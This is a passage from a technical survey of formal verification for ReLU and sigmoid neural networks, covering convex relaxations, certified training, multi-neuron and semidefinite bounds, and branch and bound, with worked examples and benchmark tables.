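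But unstable neurons don't always make the bound loose. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) points out that the relaxation is exact whenever its minimiser is also a feasible point of the original problem. For example, the margin 1 − |x| on [−1, 1] has two unstable neurons, but the relaxation is exact because it reaches its minimum of 0 at points including x = 1, where the network also outputs 0. The paper proposes two training penalties that encourage the minimiser to be feasible.

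*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how training affects the tightness of interval arithmetic. Tightness is the width of the true output range divided by the width that interval arithmetic gives, for a very small box around an input. In the running example at x = 0.5, both neurons are active and contribute slopes of 2 and −1. The true output changes at rate 2 − 1 = 1, but interval arithmetic adds the absolute values and gets 3, so the tightness is 1/3.

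Interval arithmetic is exact on a linear network with two layers only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have weights of the same sign. Random weights cancel heavily instead. For two linear layers with 500 neurons between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Training on interval bounds pushes the signs into agreement, at a price. These are the results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255:

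| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81.2 | 0.001 | not reported |
| Interval bounds as a weak penalty (IBP-R) | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 |
| Interval bounds on small parts of the box (SABR) | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| Interval bounds on the whole box | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |

The network with the tightest interval bounds has the lowest accuracy and the lowest certified accuracy of the three. At 8/255, however, interval training certifies 31.0% of images, compared with 27.9% for IBP-R. A strong verifier can prove properties of a network whose interval bounds are loose, so training only has to make the bounds tight enough for the verifier in use.

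These figures do not apply to the triangle relaxation. On a small enough box every neuron is normally stable, so the triangle relaxation would score 1 on all these networks. The measure captures only the loss from ignoring how neurons depend on each other, whereas the gaps in the 2019 experiments come from unstable neurons.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that training with a tighter relaxation can give worse certified networks. On MNIST with input changes of up to 0.3, a network trained with interval bounds reached 86.8% certified robustness, while the same network trained with CROWN reached 70.2%, even though CROWN is far tighter on a normally trained network.

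Jovanović and colleagues trace this paradox partly to jumps in the training objective. A tiny change in the weights can switch the slope of CROWN's lower line for a ReLU between 0 and 1. In the running example, where the first neuron is exactly at the switching point, this moves the bound between −1.40 and about −0.90. The gradient does not reflect this jump. They also prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation would do at least as well as a looser one, so the paradox comes from the optimisation.

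### The maximum of two inputs

Rewriting a network can tighten its bound, but it cannot always make the bound exact. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) has an exact triangle relaxation, meaning one that gives the true output range on every input box. Yet this range is easy to compute directly, because the function increases in both inputs and its values at two corners of a box give its range there.

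The proof assumes that such a network exists and zooms in. A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so there is a point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ near which every ReLU either keeps the same state or switches exactly on the diagonal. In a small box around this point, Baader and colleagues replace the network step by step with simpler ones whose relaxations are at least as tight. In the end only one ReLU is left:

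b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α·max(0, x₁ − x₂).

This can equal the maximum only if it is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). After shifting and rescaling the box to the unit square, it is the network whose upper bound was 1.5 instead of 1. The original network's relaxation was no tighter, so it was not exact either.

The theorem rules out exact bounds but not very close ones. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a closed bounded set and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds that match the function's true ranges within that tolerance.

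The condition "on every input box" is essential as well. Let y = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), and consider the network

1 − max(0, 1 − y).

Let y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The network 1 − ReLU(1 − y) equals max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square. The triangle relaxation allows y to range over [0, 1.5] there, but the outer ReLU caps the output at 1, so the computed output range is exactly [0, 1]. On the smaller square [0, 0.5]², the outer ReLU is always active and no longer limits the output, so the computed upper bound is 0.75, although the true maximum is 0.5.

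### A point that the network never reaches

Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that relaxing several neurons jointly does not overcome the barrier altogether, although it does give the exact range of max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square. The latest version of their paper comes with proofs of all its theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

They consider the strongest relaxation that treats one layer at a time. It takes the set of values that the earlier constraints allow, and forms the convex hull of the whole next layer's graph over that set. Their example is the network whose first-layer outputs u₁ and u₂ fill a triangle with two thin arms. It has two inputs in [−1, 1] and the first-layer pre-activations

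- z₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5;
- z₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

The affine map turns the input square into a parallelogram with corners (2, −1), (−1, 2), (−3, 0) and (0, −3). The ReLUs then set negative coordinates to zero. The part where both coordinates are positive is unchanged and forms the triangle. The part with z₁ > 0 and z₂ < 0 is projected onto the horizontal axis and reaches (2, 0). Likewise, the part with z₂ > 0 and z₁ < 0 is projected onto the vertical axis and reaches (0, 2).

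The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. Its true minimum is 1. On the triangle, the sum equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1 because u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. On each arm, one of the outputs is 0, so its term equals 1.

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the tips of the arms. The midpoint of the tips is the unreachable point (1, 1), where the remaining function is 0. The input halfway between the two inputs, (−1, 0), produces (0.5, 0.5) instead, where the margin is 1.

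The constraints for later layers cannot exclude (1, 1), because they must admit every pair (u₁, u₂) that the earlier constraints allow. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0, and it is exactly 0 because the output is a sum of four nonnegative ReLUs. The triangle relaxation also gives 0, so treating each layer's neurons jointly does not improve the bound in this case.

The same failure can occur with only one input. In the running example, the first layer's outputs (y₁, y₂) follow a bent path from (0, 0) through (0, 0.5) to (1, 1.5). The midpoint of its ends, (0.5, 0.75), is not on the path. If a second hidden layer computes |y₁ − 0.5| + |y₂ − 0.75|, the true minimum is 0.25, but every layer-by-layer relaxation allows 0, the value at that midpoint. A joint relaxation avoids this problem for the original margin 0.6 + 2y₁ − y₂, because a linear function has the same minimum over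 a set as over its convex hull.

### Arbitrarily large errors

Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant multiplies the error by the same constant. So for any nontrivial input polytope and any threshold T, there is a ReLU network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum. This result is weak on its own, because the multiplication also scales the network's true output range.

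Mao, Zhang and Vechev therefore prove a relative version too. For x in [−1, 1], take the first-layer outputs u₁ = max(0, x) and u₂ = max(0, 1 − x). The function

u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

is zero for every x, because either u₁ is zero or u₁ + u₂ = 1. At (0.5, 1), which lies in the convex hull of the outputs, it is 0.25. A second ReLU network can approximate a large multiple of this function as closely as one likes. The true outputs then stay within a fixed narrow range, while the range that the relaxation allows grows with the multiple. The ratio between the two widths has no upper limit.

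Constraints that link several layers could exclude the unreachable point. If the constraints span all the layers, the relaxation is the convex hull of the whole network's graph, and its lower boundary is the convex envelope of the margin, whose minimum equals the true minimum margin. But for any fixed fraction below 1 and any chosen amount of error, there are networks on which even the best relaxation spanning that fraction of the layers is off by more than that amount.

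The network in the earlier example has five layers, counting affine maps and ReLUs separately, with two before the point (u₁, u₂) and three after it. Between these two parts, the proof inserts 55 layers that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged, for a total of 60. A relaxation that spans 90% of the layers has constraints that cover 54 consecutive layers, too few to cross the 55 inserted ones. Each constraint can therefore relate u₁ and u₂ to the input side or the output side, but not both, so the point (1, 1) stays feasible and the bound is again at most 0.

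Mao, Zhang and Vechev call this a "universal convex barrier" and extend the result on absolute errors to sigmoid and tanh.

### Some networks, not every network

These theorems show that for any choice of relaxation, input polytope and error threshold, there is a network, which may depend on that choice, on which the relaxation fails by more than the threshold. The theorems do not establish that the relaxation fails on a given network, or how often it fails on trained ones. Even the triangle relaxation is exact if every neuron is stable, and on the certified MNIST network at ε = 0.3 it overestimated the robust error by only 0.32 percentage points.

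The failures also depend on how a network represents its function. For any network f and any one input polytope, Mao, Zhang and Vechev construct an equivalent network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of f, they append

m + max(0, f − m) − max(0, f − M),

which leaves every real output unchanged and clips everything else to [m, M]. They present this as a power that neuron-wise relaxations lack, citing the theorem on max(x₁, x₂). But that theorem demands exactness on every box, while the clipping works for one chosen input set. For one set, the nested form

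M − max(0, M − m − max(0, f − m))

does the same job, and interval arithmetic is already enough to bound it exactly. The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one lies between 0 and M − m, and the output lies between m and M. Both constructions need the true minimum m as an ingredient, which is the number that the verifier was supposed to find.

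## Convexifying several neurons or layers together

The convex envelope of a sum of functions is at least as high as the sum of their separate envelopes. Similarly, the convex hull of the points that satisfy several constraints lies inside the intersection of the constraints' separate hulls. A verifier can therefore tighten its bound by convexifying larger pieces of the network, but larger pieces have more complicated hulls.

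In the two-neuron network, one extra inequality is enough. As x runs from −1 to 1, the point (x, y₁, y₂) follows a bent path with corners (−1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1.5). The convex hull of this path is a tetrahedron, described by

- y₁ ≥ 0;
- y₂ ≥ 1.5y₁;
- y₂ ≥ x + 0.5;
- y₂ ≤ 0.5(x + 1) + 0.5y₁.

The last inequality limits one neuron's output in terms of the other's, which no pair of triangles can do. At the triangle relaxation's minimiser, x = 0 and y₁ = 0, it allows y₂ to be at most 0.5 instead of 0.75. Substituting it into the margin gives

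0.6 + 2y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.1 + 1.5y₁ − 0.5x.

Since y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≥ x, the right side is at least max(0.1 − 0.5x, 0.1 + x), which is the biconjugate g**. Its minimum is 0.1, which proves the property.

Listing the corners of the path is easy with one input and two neurons, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the piece. Practical methods therefore use pieces whose hulls they can describe, search or approximate with little computation.

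### One ReLU and all its inputs

The triangle relaxation limits a neuron's output only through its pre-activation. A tighter relaxation is the convex hull of all points (x, y) with y = max(0, w·x + b), where the vector x of the previous layer's outputs ranges over a box. Ross Anderson and colleagues described this hull in a mixed-integer formulation with one extra variable per neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives explicit inequalities for it in x and y alone.

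The lower side of the hull is the same as before, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b, because the ReLU of an affine function is convex. The upper side changes. Take max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + y with y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) on the unit square. Here the hull's upper inequalities are

y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂.

The triangle's upper bound on y, 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 1), is only the average of the hull's two upper bounds, x₁ and 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides of y ≤ 1 − x₂ gives x₂ + y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. The triangle gives 1.5 because it allows y = 0.5 at the corner (1, 1), where the hull forces y to be 0. The hull therefore gives the exact lower bound of 0.25 on the margin 1.25 − max(x₁, x₂), while the triangle gives −0.25.

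The bound is exact on every input box because the margin is linear in x₁, x₂ and y. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) achieves this with the triangle relaxation.

For a general neuron, let pᵢ be the end of input i's interval at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and qᵢ the other end. For a set I of inputs, let r(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at pᵢ and all others are at qᵢ. The hull has one upper inequality for every set I and every further input h such that r(I) ≥ 0 but adding h to I makes r negative:

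y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + r(I)·(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. For max(x₁, x₂), r is 0 when I contains one of the inputs and −1 when it contains both, which gives the two inequalities above.

A neuron with d inputs can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ times "d choose ⌈d/2⌉" of these inequalities. That is 6 for three inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. A program can't list them all when d is large, but it can easily find the one that a given point violates most. It rescales each input so that pᵢ becomes 0 and qᵢ becomes 1, and sorts the inputs by their rescaled values, smallest first. It then moves them into I in that order until the next input, which is h, would make r(I) negative. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a linear-time version that avoids the sorting.

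The gain over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Let n inputs range over [0, 1], with n even, and let the pre-activation be x₁ + … + xₙ − n/2. At a corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are 0, the ReLU outputs 0. The joint hull is exact at corners, so its upper bound there is also 0, while the triangle's upper bound, the chord, is n/4.

In the running example, each neuron has only one input, so its joint hull is the triangle and the bound stays at −0.15.

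### Adding the inequalities only when needed

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers that search for violated inequalities. OptC2V solves the linear program with triangles, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and repeats this three times for every bound it computes. FastC2V first computes a bound with a backward pass that uses single lines. A forward pass then recovers the values of all the neurons at the relaxed minimum. Where these values violate one of the new inequalities, that inequality replaces the neuron's upper line. A second backward pass computes a new bound, and FastC2V keeps the better of the two.

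The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust. "Triangle LP" is the best neuron-by-neuron relaxation, with every intermediate bound computed by linear programming. The kPoly verifier, discussed below, convexifies small groups of neurons. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack failed.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly | No attack found |
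|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

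FastC2V beats the triangle LP on six of the seven networks, although it keeps only one upper and one lower line per neuron. On the 9 × 200 network, it took 57 seconds per image on average, compared with 2,825 for the triangle LP and 3,451 for OptC2V. The remaining gap is large. On that network, OptC2V left 383 images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The linear programming solver takes most of the running time. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024) therefore solve the dual of Anderson and colleagues' relaxation instead. The dual has one multiplier for each of the exponentially many inequalities, so a solver can store only a few of them. Their Active Set method starts with the multipliers for the triangle relaxation and improves them by supergradient ascent. At intervals, it adds the inequalities in each layer that the current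 minimiser violates most. It sets all other multipliers to zero, so it can stop at any time with a valid bound.

Active Set's memory use grows with each addition. A second method, Saddle Point, uses Frank–Wolfe-type steps and needs memory proportional only to the number of neurons, but it restricts the range of the multipliers, which can loosen the bound. On graphics processors, both methods obtain better bounds than a commercial solver in about a tenth of the time.

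De Palma and colleagues also found that the joint hull can be worse than the triangle if the verifier ignores the pre-activation bounds it has already computed. The deeper version of the running example shows why. Its neuron p = max(0, v) has the pre-activation v = 0.6 + 2y₁ − y₂, with y₁ in [0, 1] and y₂ in [0, 1.5]. Over this box, the joint hull gives

p ≤ 0.6 + 2y₁ − 0.4y₂ and p ≤ 1.5 + 1.1y₁ − y₂.

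At y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.75, these allow p to be as large as 0.3. But we already know from linear programming that v lies in [−0.15, 1.1], and the triangle on this interval forces p to be 0 at the same point. The joint hull is looser there because it covers the whole box of y₁ and y₂. De Palma and colleagues therefore include the pre-activation bounds alongside the new inequalities.

### S-shaped activations of several inputs

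For sigmoid and tanh, the joint hull has curved sides, and corner values no longer determine it. Carrasco and Muñoz compute it recursively. Flipping and rescaling the inputs turns any box into [0, 1]ⁿ and makes all the weights positive. Let f(x) = σ(w·x + b), and let t be the tie point of σ between the smallest and largest pre-activation, where the chord from the left end touches the curve. The upper envelope at a point x then follows from these rules:

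- If w·x + b ≥ t, the envelope equals f(x).
- Otherwise, extend the ray from the origin through x until it leaves the box at a point x′. If w·x′ + b ≥ t, the envelope is the height of the scalar chord at w·x + b.
- If w·x′ + b < t, some coordinate of x′ equals 1, so x′ lies on a face of the box with one variable fewer. Compute the envelope on that face at x′ by the same rules, then interpolate in a straight line between this value and f(0).

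Carrasco and Muñoz illustrate the formula with a sigmoid whose weights are 10 and 5 and whose bias is −10. At the point (0.1, 0.5), the pre-activation is −6.5. The tie point is about 2.44. The ray from the origin through (0.1, 0.5) leaves the square at (0.2, 1), where the pre-activation is −3, so the third rule applies. On the face x₂ = 1, the pre-activation ranges over [−5, 5], the new tie point is about 1.76, and the chord's height at −3 is 0.257. Since (0.1, 0.5) is halfway between the origin, where f is nearly 0, and (0.2, 1), the envelope there is 0.129. The scalar envelope, which uses only the pre-activation, gives 0.259.

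With n inputs, the recursion needs at most n scalar envelopes. The same formula gives the lower envelope after a reflection, as with a single input. For a convex activation such as the ReLU, the recursion reduces to an older rule that sorts the inputs from largest to smallest, switches them from 0 to 1 in that order, and multiplies each resulting increase in f by the value of the input that caused it. For max(x₁, x₂), after flipping x₂, this gives the smaller of x₁ and 1 − x₂ as the upper bound on y.

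At almost every point, the envelope's gradient gives a tangent plane that a solver can add as a linear inequality. Carrasco and Muñoz prove the formula but do not test it in a verifier.

### Groups of neurons in one layer

The running example needs an inequality between two neurons. k-ReLU, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, derives such inequalities, as does the later PRIMA. kPoly is based on k-ReLU. According to Carrasco and Muñoz, these methods start from linear inequalities on the pre-activations of a group of neurons and construct inequalities that involve several outputs. The exact hull is usually intractable, so the methods keep the groups small and the starting inequalities simple.

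The starting inequalities must relate the pre-activations to each other, because over a box a joint hull is no tighter than the separate triangles. In the running example, that relation is z₂ = z₁ + 0.5.

A cheaper approach fixes the coefficients of the new inequality in advance and computes only its constant. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* subtracts from each output a multiple of its pre-activation, using the slope of the neuron's upper or lower line. It then adds or subtracts these differences and bounds the result. In the running example the upper slopes are 0.5 and 0.75, and one such inequality is

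(y₂ − 0.75z₂) − (y₁ − 0.5z₁) ≤ δ.

To find δ, the method considers each combination of active and inactive neurons, bounds the left side in each case, and keeps the largest bound. The left side is at most −0.125 when both neurons are inactive, and at most 0.125 when only the second is active or both are. So δ = 0.125, and the inequality becomes y₂ ≤ 0.5 + 0.25x + y₁. The margin is then at least 0.1 + y₁ − 0.25x, whose minimum over the triangle for y₁ is 0.1. This inequality is looser than the tetrahedron's, but it also proves the property. On larger networks, the bound for each case comes from a relaxation, so δ may be larger than necessary.

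For a group of d neurons, there are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 ways to combine the differences with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 that involve at least two neurons, which gives 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To limit computation, the method handles only two or three neurons at a time. It chooses them with a score adapted from branch and bound, where such scores are used to find the neuron whose case split should improve the bound most. The method sums the scores in each layer, picks the layer with the highest total, and takes the highest-scoring neurons there.

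The experiments used the complete verifier Marabou on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. The new inequalities tightened the bounds only once, before any splitting. With inequalities for selected neurons, Marabou solved 301 queries, compared with 202 when it used DeepPoly alone. A version that generated inequalities for nearly all neurons solved only 94, mostly because it was too slow. On a network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, the selective version solved 98 of 100 queries, DeepPoly alone solved 33, and the version with nearly all neurons solved none. But on a network with products and softmax, the version with nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries while the selective version solved 29, so a small selection can miss useful inequalities.

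### Semidefinite relaxations

All the relaxations so far replace graphs of activation functions by their hulls. Semidefinite relaxations start instead from a quadratic description of the ReLU. The equation y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

Let v be the vector containing 1 and all the network's variables, and let V be the matrix of all products vᵢvⱼ. The objective and all the constraints are linear in the entries of V, and the only nonconvex condition is V = vvᵀ. This condition makes V positive semidefinite, because aᵀVa = (a·v)² ≥ 0 for every vector a. The relaxation replaces V = vvᵀ with the weaker, convex condition that V is positive semidefinite.

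Under mild conditions, the Lagrangian dual gives the same lower bound as the semidefinite relaxation. Each choice of multipliers for the quadratic constraints gives a lower bound, which is the minimum of the resulting quadratic Lagrangian over all values of the variables. This minimum is −∞ unless the Lagrangian's quadratic part is positive semidefinite. As with the layer equations, the best of these bounds is the biconjugate at zero of a perturbation function, which now allows errors in the quadratic constraints.

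With only the constraints for the two ReLUs and x² ≤ 1, the relaxation gives a bound of −0.209 on the running example, which is worse than the bound from the triangles. One can read the entries of V as averages of products. At the minimiser, x averages 0 and x² averages 1. The constraint y₂² = y₂(x + 0.5) then allows y₂ to average up to (0.5 + √1.25)/2 ≈ 0.809, while the chord allows only 0.75. No constraint contains the product y₁y₂, so the relaxation does not link the two neurons. Adding the chord raises the bound back to −0.15.

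The relaxation is much more useful when the input set is quadratic, such as a Euclidean ball. *SDP-CROWN* reports results for a small MNIST network with input changes of Euclidean length up to 1. The triangle LP verified 9% of the images and a full semidefinite method verified 53%, close to the upper limit of 54% given by the attack. But the semidefinite method took about 0.3 hours per image, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. It was too slow for the other eight networks in the comparison.

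### A semidefinite bound with one multiplier per layer

SDP-CROWN avoids the large matrix by using the semidefinite relaxation only to improve the intercept of a linear bound. For a layer with output coefficients c and a chosen slope vector s, it needs a number h such that

c·ReLU(x) ≥ s·x + h

for every x in a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ. The best h is the minimum of c·ReLU(x) − s·x over the ball. *SDP-CROWN* derives its bound on this minimum from a semidefinite program, but pricing the ball constraint with a single multiplier gives the same formula. Add ½λ(‖x − x̂‖² − ρ²), with λ > 0, to the function and minimise over all x. The added term is never positive inside the ball, so the result is a valid lower bound. Each coordinate now has its own minimisation, with one case for xᵢ ≥ 0 and one for xᵢ ≤ 0, and the total is

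h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

where φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − sᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, sᵢ + λx̂ᵢ and 0. Every positive λ gives a valid h, so gradient ascent can search for a good one along with the slopes. For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives the exact minimum, such as the constant −0.71 in the earlier example on the unit disc.

This adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite method needs about n² for a layer of n neurons. On the largest network tested, a CIFAR-10 model with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the images in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN verified 2.5%. An attack gave an upper limit of 72.5% on the share of images that could be verified.

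Training limited how strongly these networks amplify input changes, so even crude bounds are useful. Multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors verified 47.5% of the images on the same network in about a second. On the small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% of the images, compared with 53% for the full semidefinite method and 41% for GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes and splits the problem into cases. SDP-CROWN was far faster than both, at 2.5 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN's advantage is specific to Euclidean balls.

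### Products that cannot be negative

The plain semidefinite relaxation ignores many valid inequalities, because it does not require that products of nonnegative quantities be nonnegative. In the running example, let n₁ = y₁ − x and n₂ = y₂ − x − 0.5, the amounts by which the outputs exceed their pre-activations. The ReLU constraints say that y₁, n₁, y₂ and n₂ are nonnegative and that y₁n₁ = y₂n₂ = 0. With these two equations, the margin minus 0.1 equals

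y₁ + ½n₁ + ½(1 + x)n₁ + 2y₁n₂ + 2(n₂ − ½n₁)².

Every term is nonnegative, so the margin is at least 0.1. The semidefinite condition ensures that the square term is nonnegative in the relaxation, but the product constraints (1 + x)n₁ ≥ 0 and y₁n₂ ≥ 0 must be added separately. With them, the relaxation gives the exact minimum. The product y₁n₂ provides the link between the neurons that was missing.

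In general, one writes the whole problem in nonnegative variables and requires every entry of the product matrix to be nonnegative as well as the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This is the doubly non-negative relaxation. A stronger condition requires V to be completely positive, meaning that it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, recount a result of Brown and colleagues that this condition makes the relaxation exact for feedforward ReLU networks. The problem is then convex and has the true minimum, but even deciding whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The three bounds are ordered:

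semidefinite ≤ doubly non-negative ≤ completely positive = true minimum.

The doubly non-negative relaxation still takes a lot of computation to solve, because standard solvers work with the full matrix. Zhang and colleagues replace that matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The smaller problem is nonconvex, so a solver may return a local minimum above the relaxation's true minimum. The returned value is therefore not a proven lower bound on the margin. To prove that it is a lower bound, they search for multipliers that make a certificate matrix positive semidefinite. Many sets of multipliers satisfy the usual optimality conditions, and the set the solver returns may fail when another would succeed, so they look for the set that maximizes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

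On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method found the exact minimum in 95% of cases. Across all tests on small networks, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column solver reached the relaxation's minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape. The certificate never confirmed a wrong answer, but finding one requires solving a full-size semidefinite problem, so the faster solver does not yet give a faster proof. It is still unknown whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks.

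### When separate neuron hulls are enough

Some networks do not need joint treatment of neurons at all. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, study networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. Their relaxation seeks a proof like the one above for the running example, a sum of squares and of squares multiplied by constraints, with total degree at most four. They prove that it gives the exact optimum under these conditions:

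- Each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron.
- Two neurons that share inputs depend on them through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor.
- Whatever values the shared inputs take, each neuron's other inputs can still make its pre-activation positive or negative.
- The objective depends on the inputs only through the same weighted sums as the neurons do.

The proof shows that the joint hull of two such neurons is the intersection of their one-neuron hulls, with the shared sum as a common variable. A linear program that uses the hulls of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues is therefore exact in these cases too, without any semidefinite constraint.

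Azuma and colleagues analyze a network with four inputs in [−1, 1] and a largest output of 6.5. The property "the output stays below 6.8" therefore has a minimum margin of 0.3. Triangles bound the output above by 7, which gives a margin of −0.2, while the one-neuron hulls give the exact margin. The running example violates the third condition because its neurons have no inputs of their own. Fixing x fixes both signs, and the inequality that links y₁ and y₂ is needed.

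### Costs and gains

These experiments use different networks, input sets and time limits, so the gains in the table are not directly comparable. Unless stated otherwise, gains are measured against the triangle LP.

| Convexified together | Cost | Largest network reported | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU and its inputs (OptC2V) | exponentially many inequalities, but linear time to find a violated one | six-layer convolutional network | 528 images proved instead of 307 (MNIST, 9 × 200) |
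| One S-shaped activation and its inputs | up to n scalar envelopes per point | none tested | upper bound 0.129 instead of 0.259 in the sigmoid example |
| Small groups in a layer (kPoly) | approximate hull of each group | six-layer convolutional network | 506 images proved instead of 307 (MNIST, 9 × 200) |
| Two or three selected neurons | 4 or 20 combinations, each with case splits | eight layers of 100 neurons | 301 queries solved instead of 202 with DeepPoly |
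| All products in the network, semidefinite | cubic in the number of neurons | small MNIST network | 53% verified instead of 9% |
| A ReLU layer on a Euclidean ball (SDP-CROWN) | one extra parameter per layer | about 65,000 neurons | 81.5% verified instead of 10% (small convolutional MNIST network) |
| All products, doubly non-negative | cubic, or a two-column solver plus a full-size certificate | ten hidden neurons in the main test | exact minimum in 95% of cases |

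## Splitting the domain and checking the final bound

A verifier can also tighten its bound without a better relaxation by splitting the domain into pieces and bounding the margin on each one. Shrinking the domain never lowers an envelope, and the smallest bound among the pieces is valid for the whole domain. Complete verifiers keep splitting until every piece has a positive bound or they find a counterexample.

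### How fast the gap closes

For a smooth activation σ, the gap between the function and its envelope shrinks with the square of the interval's length. Suppose that the second derivative of σ stays between −M and M on [l, u], and consider

σ(z) − (M/2)(z − l)(u − z).

Its second derivative is σ″(z) + M, which is never negative, so this function is convex. It is nowhere above σ on [l, u], because z − l and u − z are nonnegative there. The convex envelope is at least as high, so the gap is at most (M/2)(z − l)(u − z). The largest value of this product, at the midpoint, is

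M(u − l)²/8.

Applying the argument to −σ gives the same limit for the upper envelope. The function −x² has M = 2 and reaches the limit. For tanh, M is about 0.77, so the gap on any interval of length 0.1 is below 0.001.

The formula does not cover the ReLU, whose gap shrinks only in proportion to the interval's length as long as zero is inside the interval. Splitting the interval at zero removes the gap, because the ReLU is linear on each side.

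Splitting the running example's input domain at x = 0 is enough to prove the property. On [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0, and the second has a pre-activation in [−0.5, 0.5]. The chord 0.5(x + 1) bounds the second neuron's output from above, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.5(x + 1) = 0.1 − 0.5x. On [0, 1], both neurons are active and the margin is exactly 0.1 + x. The minimum margin on each half is 0.1.

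A badly placed cut helps less. If we cut at x = 0.5 instead, the right piece has a bound of 0.6, but both neurons remain unstable on the left piece, where the bound is −0.07.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound L on its margin.
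2. If L > 0, close the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a candidate input, such as the relaxation's minimiser. If the margin there is zero or negative, stop, because the property is false.
4. If the candidate is not a counterexample, choose a neuron or an input, cut its range in two, and add both subproblems to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property is true.

De Palma and colleagues rely on a subproblem's bound being at least as tight as its parent's. This holds automatically when the verifier solves the relaxation to its optimum. A method that chooses its bounding lines by a fixed rule may compute a lower bound for the subproblem that is looser than the parent's, but it can then keep the parent's bound, which is still valid.

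In a ReLU network with m unstable neurons, neuron cuts produce at most 2ᵐ final pieces, and a linear program solves each exactly. For a curved activation, no finite number of cuts makes the relaxation exact. But if the cuts eventually shrink every interval, the gaps go to zero, so the loop ends unless the true minimum is exactly zero.

Splitting the input ranges works well for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split the pre-activation ranges of hidden neurons instead.

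Tighter relaxations remain useful in branch and bound. Chiu and colleagues report that branch and bound widened their method's lead in verified accuracy from 17–57.5 to 27–63.5 percentage points on the five networks whose training did not limit how strongly they amplify input changes.

### Pricing a cut with a multiplier

A cut on an input shrinks the input box. A cut on a hidden neuron adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, which plain backward substitution does not impose on the input. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each condition. For z ≥ 0 it subtracts βz from the margin, and for z ≤ 0 it adds βz.

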